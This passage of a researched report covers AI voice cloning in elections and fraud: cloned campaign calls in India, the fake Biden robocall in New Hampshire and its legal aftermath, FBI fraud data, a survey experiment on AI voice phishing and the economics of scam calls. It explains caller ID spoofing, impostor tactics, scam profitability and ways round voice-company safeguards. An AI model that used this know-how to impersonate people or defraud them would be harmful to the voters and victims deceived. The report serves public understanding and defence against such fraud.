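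The argument that cloned voices allowed dialogue with voters is weak for 2024, since most recipients could not reply. The argument that they helped politicians reach voters in more languages is stronger, but candidates can do that without hiding the clone. As with Mayor Adams' calls in New York, a candidate could open by saying that software had translated the message and was speaking it in his voice. There is no sign that the Indian companies tested whether voters would still have been pleased. Shukla was more worried in May, while voting was still under way, and warned that the technology could destroy trusted relationships as well as build them.

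No published study compares the votes of people who received the calls with those of similar people who did not. The suppliers do not appear to have asked voters for permission before calling them.

### What the authorities have required since

During the 2024 campaign, no binding rule required callers to disclose that a voice was cloned. In March the technology ministry asked platforms to provide for labels on synthetic media, but Shukla explains that its advisory had no legal force. In May, after a doctored video of the home minister appeared, the Election Commission told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of notice, but a party that had phoned voters using an approved clone had nothing online to remove.

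The Commission issued an advisory on labelling in January 2025, according to Deccan Herald, and set a precise standard on 24 October, effective immediately. Campaign material with AI-generated or AI-altered sound must carry a label such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". For audio, the label must come in the first 10% of the running time, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025).

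For a 30-second call like iToConnect's, this standard means a spoken label within the first three seconds, about when the clone used to say the voter's name. It fits conversations poorly because nobody knows at the start how long one will last. The label's wording also matters, because a listener who hears "digitally enhanced" could reasonably think that the leader had recorded the message and someone had cleaned up the sound.

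Lokmat Times reports that the same advisory forbids unlawful content that misrepresents a person's voice without consent in a way likely to mislead voters. This consent must come from the person whose voice is copied. An authorised clone meets that condition even when it fools everyone who answers the call, so the label is the voter's only protection. The American rule instead requires consent from the person receiving the call.

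In February 2026 the government added binding rules for online platforms. Platforms must put a clear audio disclosure before synthetic audio and, where technically feasible, embed data about its origin, according to SCC Online (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells describes these as duties of intermediaries, meaning companies that host or carry other people's content. The rules clearly cover a cloned speech on Instagram, but it is less certain whether they cover a clone that a small studio makes and plays over the phone.

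Enforcement has also concentrated on social media. Between 15 March and 19 April 2026, during elections in four states and the territory of Puducherry, officials acted on more than 11,000 posts and links, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026). That total includes many kinds of unlawful content, and the Commission gave no figure for phone calls. Compliance was patchy even on social media, where posts are public. Fact-checkers at the news site The Quint found at least 19 AI-made election videos without labels between January and April, some on official party accounts.

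### State elections after 2024

Parties kept using cloned voices, although there is much less evidence of cloned phone calls after 2024. Srivastava (2024), in *Maharashtra Election Campaigns Turn Digital, Voters Express Frustration Over Automated Calls*, reported that voters in Maharashtra complained about constant automated campaign calls in November 2024. These may have been ordinary recordings, but the complaints suggest that the delight iToConnect described may fade as calls become routine.

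Voice cloning was popular in the Bihar election of late 2025. Briefly's *Cheap and powerful AI campaigns target voters in India* quotes a campaign supplier who called clones speaking local dialects "the most demanded product". BOOM found that politicians appeared to speak dialects they had never recorded, and that voters couldn't tell what was real. Much of this seems to have reached people as speeches and video clips on their phones. Outlook India reports that campaigns also used chatbots on WhatsApp and Telegram to answer voters' questions. AI conversations with voters therefore took place largely in writing, as in the US.

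Before the 2026 election in Tamil Nadu, where a clone of Jayalalithaa's voice had called voters two years earlier, the state's chief electoral officer repeated the 10% rule for audio, according to Deccan Chronicle. Neither the suppliers nor the authorities have published a count of cloned calls in the 2026 elections. Seven more states vote in 2027. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) quotes intelligence officials who are preparing for fake videos of top politicians from hostile groups, a different problem from the clones that politicians order of themselves.

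## The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On the evening of Sunday, 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage his supporters from voting. A consultant had cloned the voice without asking Biden, whereas most of the Indian politicians whose cloned voices were used in calls to voters had ordered the clones themselves. Over the next 22 months, the New Hampshire calls led to a settlement, a fine, a consent judgment, an acquittal and a default judgment.

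### What people heard

The message said that Republicans were trying to push Democrats and independents into voting in the primary. "What a bunch of malarkey," it said, using a word Biden is known for. It asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election" and ended with "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." In fact, people can vote in both elections. The message did not disclose that software had made the voice. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) contains the full script and the most detailed account of how the calls came about.

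Caller ID showed the cell number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. After the fake Biden message, a different voice told people to call the same number if they wanted no more calls. Sullivan, who was treasurer of a political committee urging Democrats to vote for Biden, had nothing to do with the calls.

Voters had to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar at Biden's request, and that he did not campaign there. The primary's unusual status later helped the man behind the calls in court.

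### Kramer, a magician and three companies

That man was Steve Kramer, a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. He had recently helped Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman running against Biden, get on the ballot in other states. Phillips' campaign denied any part in the calls, and Kramer said he had acted alone.

Kramer wrote the script and, at 8:57 on the Saturday morning, emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI software. The magician made the recording with a program from ElevenLabs, the company that had supplied Mayor Adams' voice clone in New York, and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The FCC's order doesn't include the price of the calls, but they would have cost about $480 at five cents each, the price of recorded messages in Texas in 2006.

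Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, to place the calls. Voice Broadcasting used equipment from an affiliate, the Texas-based Life Corporation, which passed the calls to phone companies, including Lingo Telecom. Kramer supplied a list of likely Democratic voters and asked for the message to play to both people and answering machines. He wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire number because people there would be "more likely to pick up". Voice Broadcasting suggested the sentence about being removed from the list, according to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). The last call went out at 7:12 on Sunday evening, less than 36 hours after Kramer emailed the script.

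### How many calls there were

Published figures for the scale of the robocall range from 5,000 to 25,000, partly because they count different things. The early figures come from the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) and WSHU's *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (2024). Lingo's figure appears in the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), in which the agency proposed to fine the company.

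| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people | Registered Democrats on the receiving end | Kramer, in an interview with investigators |
| 5,000 to 25,000 calls | Early estimate of all calls | Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service |
| About 20,000 people | People reached | A radio report carried by WSHU |
| 9,581 calls | Calls placed with Sullivan's number | Life Corporation, answering a subpoena |
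| 13,235 calls | Calls from Life that Lingo signed with Sullivan's number | Lingo, in May 2024 |
| About 25,000 calls | Calls that Kramer asked for | Kramer's email to Voice Broadcasting |

The best figure for the number of calls is probably 9,581. It comes from the company whose equipment placed them, and FCC staff found Sullivan's number on all 3,000 of the calls they checked. It is also compatible with Kramer's figure of 5,000 people if the system dialled many of them more than once.

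Lingo can't have carried 13,235 calls if Life placed only 9,581 in total, unless the two companies counted differently. Lingo reported its figure shortly before the FCC published its notice, too late for the FCC to check it. The FCC based its case on the 3,978 calls in Lingo's earlier records. None of the figures shows how many people listened to the message.

### How investigators found the source

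The calls came to light almost at once because the recording suggested ringing Sullivan. At about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the planned start, a man phoned her about a political call that seemed to have come from her number. By about eight o'clock, while out at dinner, she had received ten more calls from strangers. She rang one of them back, and a woman told her that President Biden had called. Sullivan went home to try to correct the story, and on Monday morning she reported the calls to the state attorney general's office. News outlets covered them the same day, and the White House confirmed that the recording was fake.

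The displayed number didn't help investigators find the caller, but each phone company knows which company passed it a call. State investigators identified specific calls with the help of Nomorobo and YouMail, another call-monitoring company, then asked the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, to trace them. The trace led to Lingo, then to Life and its owner, Walter Monk.

The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office announced this on 6 February, 16 days after the calls, and ordered Life to stop violating the state's election laws. On the same day the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told other phone companies that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. Lingo had already suspended its service to Life.

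Traceback had identified the companies but not their client. The attorney general could not yet comment on whether anyone had directed Life. In its 7 February answer to an FCC subpoena, Life identified Kramer as the client. The public learned his name on 23 February, when the magician told NBC News who had hired him. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. The magician said Kramer had assured him that nobody could trace a spoofed call.

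### Lingo's false signature

Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A, the top STIR/SHAKEN grade, although neither Life nor Kramer had any right to use Sullivan's number.

Lingo gave the FCC two conflicting explanations for the A-level attestation on Life's calls. In February 2024 it said that a switch had "inadvertently" assigned the rating. In March it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had certified that it would identify its customers and that it had a verified link to the numbers used. Lingo had given all of Life's calls an A based on this form.

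The FCC decided that a blanket promise from a customer did not establish a right to use a particular number. Lingo had some basis for relying on such a promise, since the technical standard names a "business agreement" as one possible way to check, but nothing in Lingo's agreement concerned Sullivan's number. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, supported the notice but warned against creating new duties for phone companies through enforcement. Under the system's definitions, the calls should have received a B, because Lingo knew its customer but had not verified the number. A lower grade might have led other phone companies to block or flag some of the calls, though the FCC did not estimate how many.

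The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls it had checked. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). It also agreed to check its customers' identities against independent records, and to give an A rating only to calls from numbers it had supplied itself. A phone company has a strong reason to settle such a case because its business depends on other companies accepting its calls, so Lingo had more to lose than Kramer by ignoring the regulator.

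### The $6 million fine

In May 2024, the FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer. He confirmed receiving the notice but never contested it, and in September the commission imposed the full amount, with one commissioner dissenting.

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 for displaying a misleading number, not for using an AI voice. The act forbids displaying such a number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. It would not have applied if Kramer had played the same recording from his own number. The FCC did not rule on AI voices until 8 February, 18 days after the calls.

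The spoofing was also easy to prove because Kramer had looked up Sullivan's number in federal campaign filings, told Voice Broadcasting in writing to use it, and later described both steps to investigators. The FCC did not have to show that the message had fooled anyone, because the law requires only intent. It also counted the stream of calls to Sullivan as a harm Kramer had planned.

To calculate the fine, the FCC doubled its usual $1,000 per spoofed call because it judged the misconduct deliberate, harmful and egregious. It then multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. The law allowed up to $14,067 per call.

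### The civil case against the companies

The League of Women Voters, a group that encourages people to vote, and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the three companies in March 2024. They sued under the federal ban on intimidating voters, the TCPA and two New Hampshire laws on political calls. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo a year later, with neither side paying the other's costs, according to the League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025).

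Life and Voice Broadcasting first tried to have the case thrown out. They argued that the call hadn't harmed the three voters, who had recognised it as a fake and voted anyway. They also argued that the message was at most misinformation, and that political calls to landlines didn't need consent.

The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire let the case continue. The Voting Rights Act also forbids attempted intimidation, so a failed attempt can still violate it. The judge considered it a threat to suggest that people who voted in the primary would lose or weaken their vote in November. This is a broad reading of intimidation, since the message did not threaten to do anything to anyone. The companies also blamed the content on Kramer alone, but the judge thought this was hard to reconcile with Voice Broadcasting's offer to add a sentence to the message.

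The two companies then settled through a *Consent Judgment* (2025) in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, signed on 23 May. They acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". The judgment includes no damages, but the companies must obtain a signed statement for every number that a client wants to display, and an employee must listen to each recording before the calls go out. If a client spoofs numbers, the companies must drop that client and alert the authorities. The signed statements are only promises, much like the form Lingo relied on. The listening rule is more useful, because an employee would probably notice the president's voice in a consultant's order.

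### A warning about AI?

Several county prosecutors had meanwhile charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. The cases went to a single trial, with 11 counts of each charge. On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 counts, as reported in NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

Kramer did not deny ordering the calls, but testified that he had meant them as a warning. He remembered thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year." He said people kept phoning him about using AI in campaigns and he was worried that there were so few rules, so he made it his New Year's resolution to do something.

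Some evidence fits this account. Kramer told investigators that he picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts and because he knew she "would blow it up". Someone who wanted only to keep voters at home would be unlikely to have chosen a number whose owner was sure to raise the alarm. The FCC did respond within weeks, and its chair at the time, Jessica Rosenworcel, presented the February ruling as a reaction to the calls.

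Kramer's behaviour afterwards doesn't fit his explanation well. On the Monday, the day before the vote, he sent the magician a link to a news story about the calls and the message "shhhhhhh". The magician said that Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer said nothing in public for five weeks and came forward only after the magician named him. He may have wanted publicity for the calls all along, but he doesn't seem to have wanted to be identified. According to the federal court, he had first asked about a Biden voice in November 2023, before any New Year's resolution. He compared himself to a person who gets through airport security to expose its flaws, but such testers work for the people in charge of security and report to them straight away.

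The jurors could acquit him without settling this question. The defence also argued that the law on voter suppression did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not approved. On the other charge, it pointed out that the message never named Biden and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. Ramer concluded from the verdict that the jurors apparently agreed. They may just as easily have believed the story about a warning, or had reasonable doubts. The verdict does not show that such calls are legal, and a case over an ordinary primary with the president on the ballot might have ended differently.

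### The default judgment

Kramer lost the civil case largely because he never took part in it. A defendant who doesn't respond concedes the facts in the complaint, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove them at trial. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), written by a magistrate judge in October, found him liable on all four claims. It explained that his acquittal did not prevent this finding, because the civil claims rested on different laws and needed only to be more likely true than not. Judge Steven McAuliffe's *Order* (2025) approved the report in November, after nobody objected.

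The court awarded each of the three voters $7,500, which is $500 under the TCPA plus $2,000 under the two state laws, with the total tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. It also banned him nationwide from running robocall campaigns that intimidate voters and from falsifying the number displayed on election calls. In addition, it barred him from making automated election calls with a recording that convincingly misrepresents what someone said, unless that person has agreed. This last ban addresses the cloned voice more directly than any other part of these proceedings, but it applies only to Kramer.

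The ruling is probably weaker than the "critical precedent" the League of Women Voters called it, because nobody argued Kramer's side. The magistrate also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree. The earlier refusal to dismiss the case will probably be more useful to future plaintiffs, since both sides had argued it.

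### Kramer refuses to pay

After the acquittal, Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's $6 million fine. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he also refused to pay the $22,500 to the voters, saying he had ignored the lawsuit because a jury had already cleared him on 22 counts. There appears to be no later report that he has paid either sum.

The FCC cannot collect the $6 million fine by itself. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2026 that an FCC fine is only an initial finding and is not binding until the Justice Department wins in federal court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). That court would hear the case afresh, so Kramer could present a defence, which he never did before the FCC. His emails about Sullivan's number would still be strong evidence against him.

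### The Wohl and Burkman calls of 2020

Much of this was possible without AI. In 2020 the political activists Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent a recorded message meant to frighten people away from voting by mail. A federal court in New York found that it threatened voters with legal, economic and physical consequences. The FCC fined the two men and Burkman's firm $5.1 million, nearly as much as it fined Kramer, but for a different offence, making prerecorded calls to cellphones without consent.

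The New Hampshire court relied on the New York rulings when it decided that a recorded message can amount to intimidation. Whether a person or a program had spoken the words made little difference to that decision. The clone gave Kramer a speaker whom Democratic voters trusted, which Wohl and Burkman had lacked. An impressionist might have achieved the same effect, but perhaps not in 76 minutes for $150.

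### Did the call keep anyone at home?

According to Fortune (2024), Kramer denied that his call had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. But Biden could have won easily and still lost some votes to the call. Kramer also told investigators that people offended by the call probably had more reason to vote, which is possible, but he offered no evidence for it.

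The court papers contain little more evidence of the call's effect on turnout. All three voters who sued had seen through the call and voted, but people who join a lawsuit with the League of Women Voters are unusually committed to voting. The woman who told Sullivan that Biden had called her may have believed it, and nobody recorded whether she voted. News coverage on Monday gave other recipients a chance to learn that the call was fake before the polls opened. Neither the FCC nor the civil court had to measure the effect on turnout, because an attempt was enough for both.

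The calls can't have kept many people from voting. If one in every hundred of the 9,581 calls had kept a voter at home, 96 votes would have been lost. Researchers might still be able to estimate the effect properly, because Life gave the FCC the list of people to call. If the calls stopped before the end of that list, researchers could use the state's voting records to compare turnout among people who were called and people who weren't. The comparison would be fair only if the order of the list was unrelated to how likely people were to vote.

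## AI voices in telephone scams and false fundraising

The fake Biden call asked voters only to stay at home, but scammers want money or personal details they can turn into money. Elections make this easier because candidates' voices are familiar and people expect campaigns to ask for donations.

On 15 October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterms, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes*, a warning that describes four schemes. In one, scammers promise a guaranteed return on a campaign contribution if the candidate wins, and urge the victim to recruit others. In another, they collect donations for a political action committee (PAC), a body that raises and spends money in US elections, but have no connection with it and keep the money. Some sell campaign merchandise and never ship it. Others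 text or email people to say they are not registered to vote, and include a link to a fake state website that collects their details for identity theft.

The FBI added that scammers use AI to make realistic voices, images and messages that impersonate candidates, campaigns, government bodies and people the victim trusts. It did not link cloned voices to any particular scheme, and the scheme aimed at voters' data uses written messages. Markovic (2026) quotes the warning accurately, but the headline, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, goes further than the FBI's warning.

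The FBI warned only that scammers "could" exploit the midterms, though it said such schemes had already targeted state and local elections. It gave no example of an AI clone of a candidate asking for money and reported no losses. Much of the warning repeats the FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024), whose opening paragraphs did not mention AI.

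A fundraising call can be fraudulent even when the voice is real. The FBI cautions that some scam PACs are officially registered, and suggests checking whether a committee spends unusually large sums on fundraising, consulting or administration. Donors can't find out about this spending from the call itself.

### Fake messages from senior officials

Firmer evidence shows that impostors have used AI voices to pose as government officials. In May 2025, the FBI warned that since April people had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials or their contacts. That July, a deepfake of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, made news (Goldman, 2025, *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI*).

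The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025) gave an earlier start date for this activity, 2023. The impostors had posed as members of Congress and as state government, White House and Cabinet officials. CyberScoop reported that they were still unidentified.

Impostors usually started with a text about something the target knew well, then almost immediately suggested moving to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There they might offer a meeting with the president or mention a possible seat on a company's board. Some asked for a copy of a passport or a transfer of money abroad. Others asked for an authentication code that would let them copy the target's contact list, which could give them new targets and people to impersonate.

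Most of this did not happen in phone calls. The FBI uses "vishing", short for voice phishing, to cover voice memos as well as the usual meaning, telephone fraud. A memo is much easier to fake than a conversation because the sender can remake it until it sounds right and doesn't have to answer questions within a second or two.

The FBI advises people to find the official's number independently and call it, and to agree on a secret word with their families. Both precautions work even if the fake voice is perfect. The FBI has not published how many people these impostors deceived or how much money they took.

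### What the loss figures cover

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It reports 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. But the FBI includes any complaint that refers to AI, however the AI was used.

| Type of fraud | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | All losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
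|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7.1 million |
| Charity | 662 | 19 | $7.9 million | $0.5 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Some of these scams used fake voices or videos of celebrities, while others used AI to write messages to thousands of people. A victim who bought a worthless "AI trading robot" could also be counted, even if no AI was involved. But someone who never realised that a voice was synthetic would have had no reason to mention AI. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't know how far AI was involved.

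The FBI's figures can't show how much AI phone calls cost Americans. They have no separate category for telephone fraud, because the FBI counts deceptive calls, texts and emails together as phishing. They also have no category for false political fundraising, and the charity figures may include none of it.

The closest figure for losses to cloned voices is the $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The FBI discusses these scams under AI but doesn't make clear whether every case involved a cloned voice. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the $893 million total. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, mentions voice cloning when it reports that total, so readers could easily overestimate the losses to cloned voices.

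Complaints of government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. AI voices may have contributed, but fewer than 1% of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Impostors were already taking hundreds of millions of dollars a year before the FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately.

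### An experiment with 4,100 Americans

Complaints cannot show how many people hear a scam and refuse. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) studied this with a survey experiment. They recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet, and also interviewed 12 people at length. They disclose that four of the eight researchers worked at Meta, which developed one of the voice models tested.

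Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, which the researchers assigned at random from 37 conditions. There were five scam scenarios:

- a call about a MasterCard account
- a call about a Gmail account
- a request for a donation
- a call involving the police and a grandmother
- a call from a sister in distress.

The study compared synthetic voices from six models (Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs) with recordings of human speakers. Participants rated the caller's persuasiveness, trustworthiness, tone and likeness to a human on five-point scales, and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

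Across the AI scam calls, 16.5% of people answered "yes" or "unsure". The share was highest, at 36.1%, for a cloned voice posing as a sister. Account scams had the lowest share, and it made little difference whether the caller mentioned MasterCard or Gmail.

Heiding and colleagues compare the scenarios by their odds, the number of people who answered "yes" or "unsure" divided by the number who refused. Compared with the MasterCard call, the odds were about 3 times as high for the donation, 3.1 times for the grandmother and 5.33 times for the sister. If these ratios are not statistically adjusted, the 36.1% for the sister implies about 10% for MasterCard and 24% for the donation.

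In recordings without a scam, participants rated the best synthetic voices, Sesame's and a cloned one, about as humanlike as a human speaker. When the caller attempted a scam, ratings fell on all four scales, for transcripts as well as recordings. People were evidently reacting to the request as well as to the sound.

Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than any other rating, whether or not they thought the caller was a machine. Heiding and colleagues conclude that public campaigns should teach people to recognise manipulation instead of synthetic speech. This advice is sensible, particularly as participants identified only about 70% of the AI voices. However, people inclined to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive, so the rating may partly reflect the decision it is supposed to explain.

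### Why the donation request did well

In three of the scenarios (MasterCard, Gmail and the donation), the listener didn't know the caller. All three used the same five AI models, but the donation scenario was by far the most successful. Since the voices were the same, the difference must come from what the callers said and asked for.

This is the most important result for political fundraising. A false fundraiser doesn't need to clone the voice of a relative or even a candidate, since an ordinary synthetic voice and an appealing cause may be enough.

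The donation result is also the hardest to interpret as evidence of deception. Anyone who gives account details to a stranger has made a mistake, but people often donate to strangers who call for a good cause. Some participants may have agreed out of generosity, and might have said yes to a genuine charity too. The survey did not distinguish them from participants the voice had fooled.

In the human-voiced version of the donation call, 32.6% of participants said "yes" or "unsure", compared with the roughly 24% that the odds imply for donation calls in general. The gap may be chance, because an even split of the participants would put only about 110 people in each condition, giving the human figure a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. This result gives no reason to think that AI raises more money per call than a person does, and US parties and charities have not reported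 any results from lawful AI fundraising calls to compare it with.

### Answers in a survey are not payments

Heiding and colleagues counted "unsure" answers as compliance. They had a reason to, since an unsure listener may still give in, but that listener may also call the bank or ask a friend. The 16.5% is therefore an upper limit on the share who said they would comply.

Participants in the experiment judged a recording. They didn't lose money or have to hang up on anyone, and they couldn't question the caller or have their doubts answered. Real voice agents would sometimes reveal that they were machines through long pauses or misheard numbers. But they could also answer objections, which might make them more persuasive than a recording.

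Real scam calls differ from the survey in other ways that could make them less or more effective. Many people don't answer calls from unknown numbers, while everyone in the survey had agreed to listen. But a real victim may be frightened and in a hurry, and a scammer can choose people who seem vulnerable. The sister's voice was presumably unfamiliar to participants, because everyone in that condition heard a prepared recording. A clone of their own sister's voice might be far more convincing, though they could also ask a question only she could answer.

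In the 12 interviews, several people said that something in the sound of the AI calls made them suspicious, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing. This casts some doubt on the idea that voice makes AI scams more dangerous than text.

Researchers can test behaviour more directly. The 2019 paper *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* describes a phishing study run by telephone to find out which features of a scam call matter. Researchers would learn much more about real losses from a similar study with current voice agents than from another survey, though they would have to deceive people without harming them.

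### Do AI scam calls pay?

Heiding and colleagues think the main danger is the low cost of automation, not any special power to persuade. They estimate that a scammer paying a human caller US wages would lose $27 an hour. A scammer would also lose money using three of the six voice models, but would make a small profit with the other three.

A scammer must first pay for the calling system, which the researchers assume takes 260 hours of work, or five hours a week for a year. At $62 an hour, roughly what a machine-learning engineer earns, the work costs $16,120. They calculate that the three profitable models would have to call continuously for 226, 282 and 655 days to earn this back. Dividing $16,120 by the hours in those periods gives profits of $2.97, $2.38 and $1.03 an hour.

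Such small profits depend heavily on the price of a call. A profit of $2.97 an hour is about five cents a minute, which is what OpenAI charges for GPT-Live before the cost of the language model behind it. *Game of Phones* (2026), a paper on AI agents that waste scammers' time by keeping them talking, puts the language model's cost at 10 to 30 cents a conversation. At six conversations an hour, that is $0.60 to $1.80, and the $1.20 difference is more than the smallest of the three profits.

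The table shows how long the most and least profitable of the three models would take to recover the development cost if one assumption changed at a time. The rows on success rates assume running costs of $5 an hour, a round number based on the prices above.

| Assumption | Profit of $2.97 an hour | Profit of $1.03 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 226 days | 655 days |
| Developer earns $20 an hour instead of $62 | 73 days | 211 days |
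| Development takes 26 hours instead of 260 | 23 days | 66 days |
| System calls 12 hours a day instead of 24 | 452 days | 1,310 days |
| Calls cost 2 cents a minute less | 161 days | 302 days |
| Calls cost 2 cents a minute more | 379 days | Never |
| Success rate is a fifth higher | 147 days | 301 days |
| Success rate is a fifth lower | 488 days | Never |

Development costs affect only how soon the scammer breaks even, and the estimate of 260 hours is probably too high by now. In the *Financial Times* article *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time*, an AI researcher explains that building a convincing phone agent used to require joining several separate tools with fragile telephone software, but no longer does.

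The original estimate is also, in effect, for one call at a time, although software can make many at once. Ten equally profitable lines would recover the $16,120 in a tenth of the time, but if each line lost money, ten would lose ten times as much as one. The payback period therefore matters much less than whether a single line makes a profit.

The profit depends mostly on how often people pay, which is the least certain number. At $5 an hour and six conversations an hour, each conversation costs about 83 cents. A scam that takes $1,000 from each victim would break even if one conversation in 1,200 succeeded. If one in 600 did, the scammer would clear $5 an hour after costs. A survey that asks people to predict their own behaviour can't distinguish between rates this low, so the estimate of $1 to $3 an hour is best read as near break-even, and possibly well above or below it.

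US wages are also a doubtful basis for comparison. The FBI reports that criminal groups in Southeast Asia, using trafficking victims as forced labour, are largely behind the cryptocurrency investment scams that took $7.2 billion from Americans in 2025. These groups pay far less for labour than an American employer would. If a caller cost them $27 an hour less than Heiding and colleagues assume, human calls would break even too. AI would save these groups less money than a comparison with US wages suggests, though it could still let them make more calls in more languages.

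The thin margins also make these scams vulnerable to decoys. *Game of Phones* proposes that phone companies redirect suspicious calls to an AI agent that plays along. Wasting an AI caller's time does less damage than wasting a human caller's, but the scammer still pays for every minute. At running costs of $5 an hour, decoys would wipe out the profit if they took up between 17% and 37% of a scammer's calling time. This would work only if phone companies recognised enough of the scam calls, which is difficult because many illegal calls carry a good caller ID grade.

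### What voice companies do to prevent misuse

Voice companies generally forbid fraud and impersonation in their terms, and many ask customers to confirm that they have permission to copy a voice. This does little to stop someone who is planning a crime. Some companies go further and require the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, refuse to copy well-known politicians' voices, or put a hidden signal in the audio that identifies it as synthetic. OpenAI's restrictions on custom voices serve the same purpose.

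These measures have gaps. The magician who made the New Hampshire clone used a commercial program to copy Joe Biden's voice without permission, and told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes. Anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can avoid a company's checks. Heiding and colleagues call for safeguards that users can't easily remove, closer monitoring of how customers use the models, and better records of where audio came from.

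In their experiment, the researchers obtained scam recordings from six leading models, which is some evidence that existing safeguards are weak. It isn't conclusive, because researchers may have access that ordinary customers lack, and one of the models belonged to the employer of half the team.

Limits on voice cloning would do little to stop false fundraising, because the donation scam used ordinary synthetic voices, which any customer may use. Monitoring what the agent says might not help much either, since a fake committee can use the same words as a real one. A voice company would have to check its customer's identity and right to raise money for the cause, much as phone companies are supposed to check a caller's right to use a number.

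## The US consent rule and the 2026 petition to lift it for political calls

The US consent rule for robocalls to cellphones applies to all callers, not only the dishonest ones that voice and phone companies try to catch. The exceptions are emergencies and calls the FCC has exempted. On 31 August 2026, nine weeks before the midterm elections, Club for Growth, a right-leaning economic policy group, asked the FCC to exempt political calls.

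### Why an AI voice counts as artificial

The TCPA restricts calls with an "artificial" voice but does not define the word. The FCC applied it to AI-generated voices in a declaratory ruling on what existing law requires, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The FCC reasoned that a cloned or invented voice is artificial "because a person is not speaking", however human it sounds. It cited a 2023 appeals court decision that had already described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". Twenty-six state attorneys general had asked for this reading, and no commenter opposed it.

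The ruling covers live conversations as well as recordings. The FCC wrote that the TCPA allows no exception for technology that claims to be the equivalent of a live agent. It relied on a 2020 decision about soundboards, which let a call-centre worker listen to the person and reply by clicking on recorded clips. The FCC held that these calls used a prerecorded voice even though a human chose every clip. That reasoning applies more clearly to an AI voice agent, because no human has to take part in the call.

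Campaigns had some warning of this. On 16 November 2023, about a month before Ashley began phoning voters in Pennsylvania, the FCC wrote in a notice of inquiry that its authority covered AI that talks to people "as though they were live human callers". The notice had already cast doubt on the view, reported at Ashley's launch, that a personalised conversation was not a robocall.

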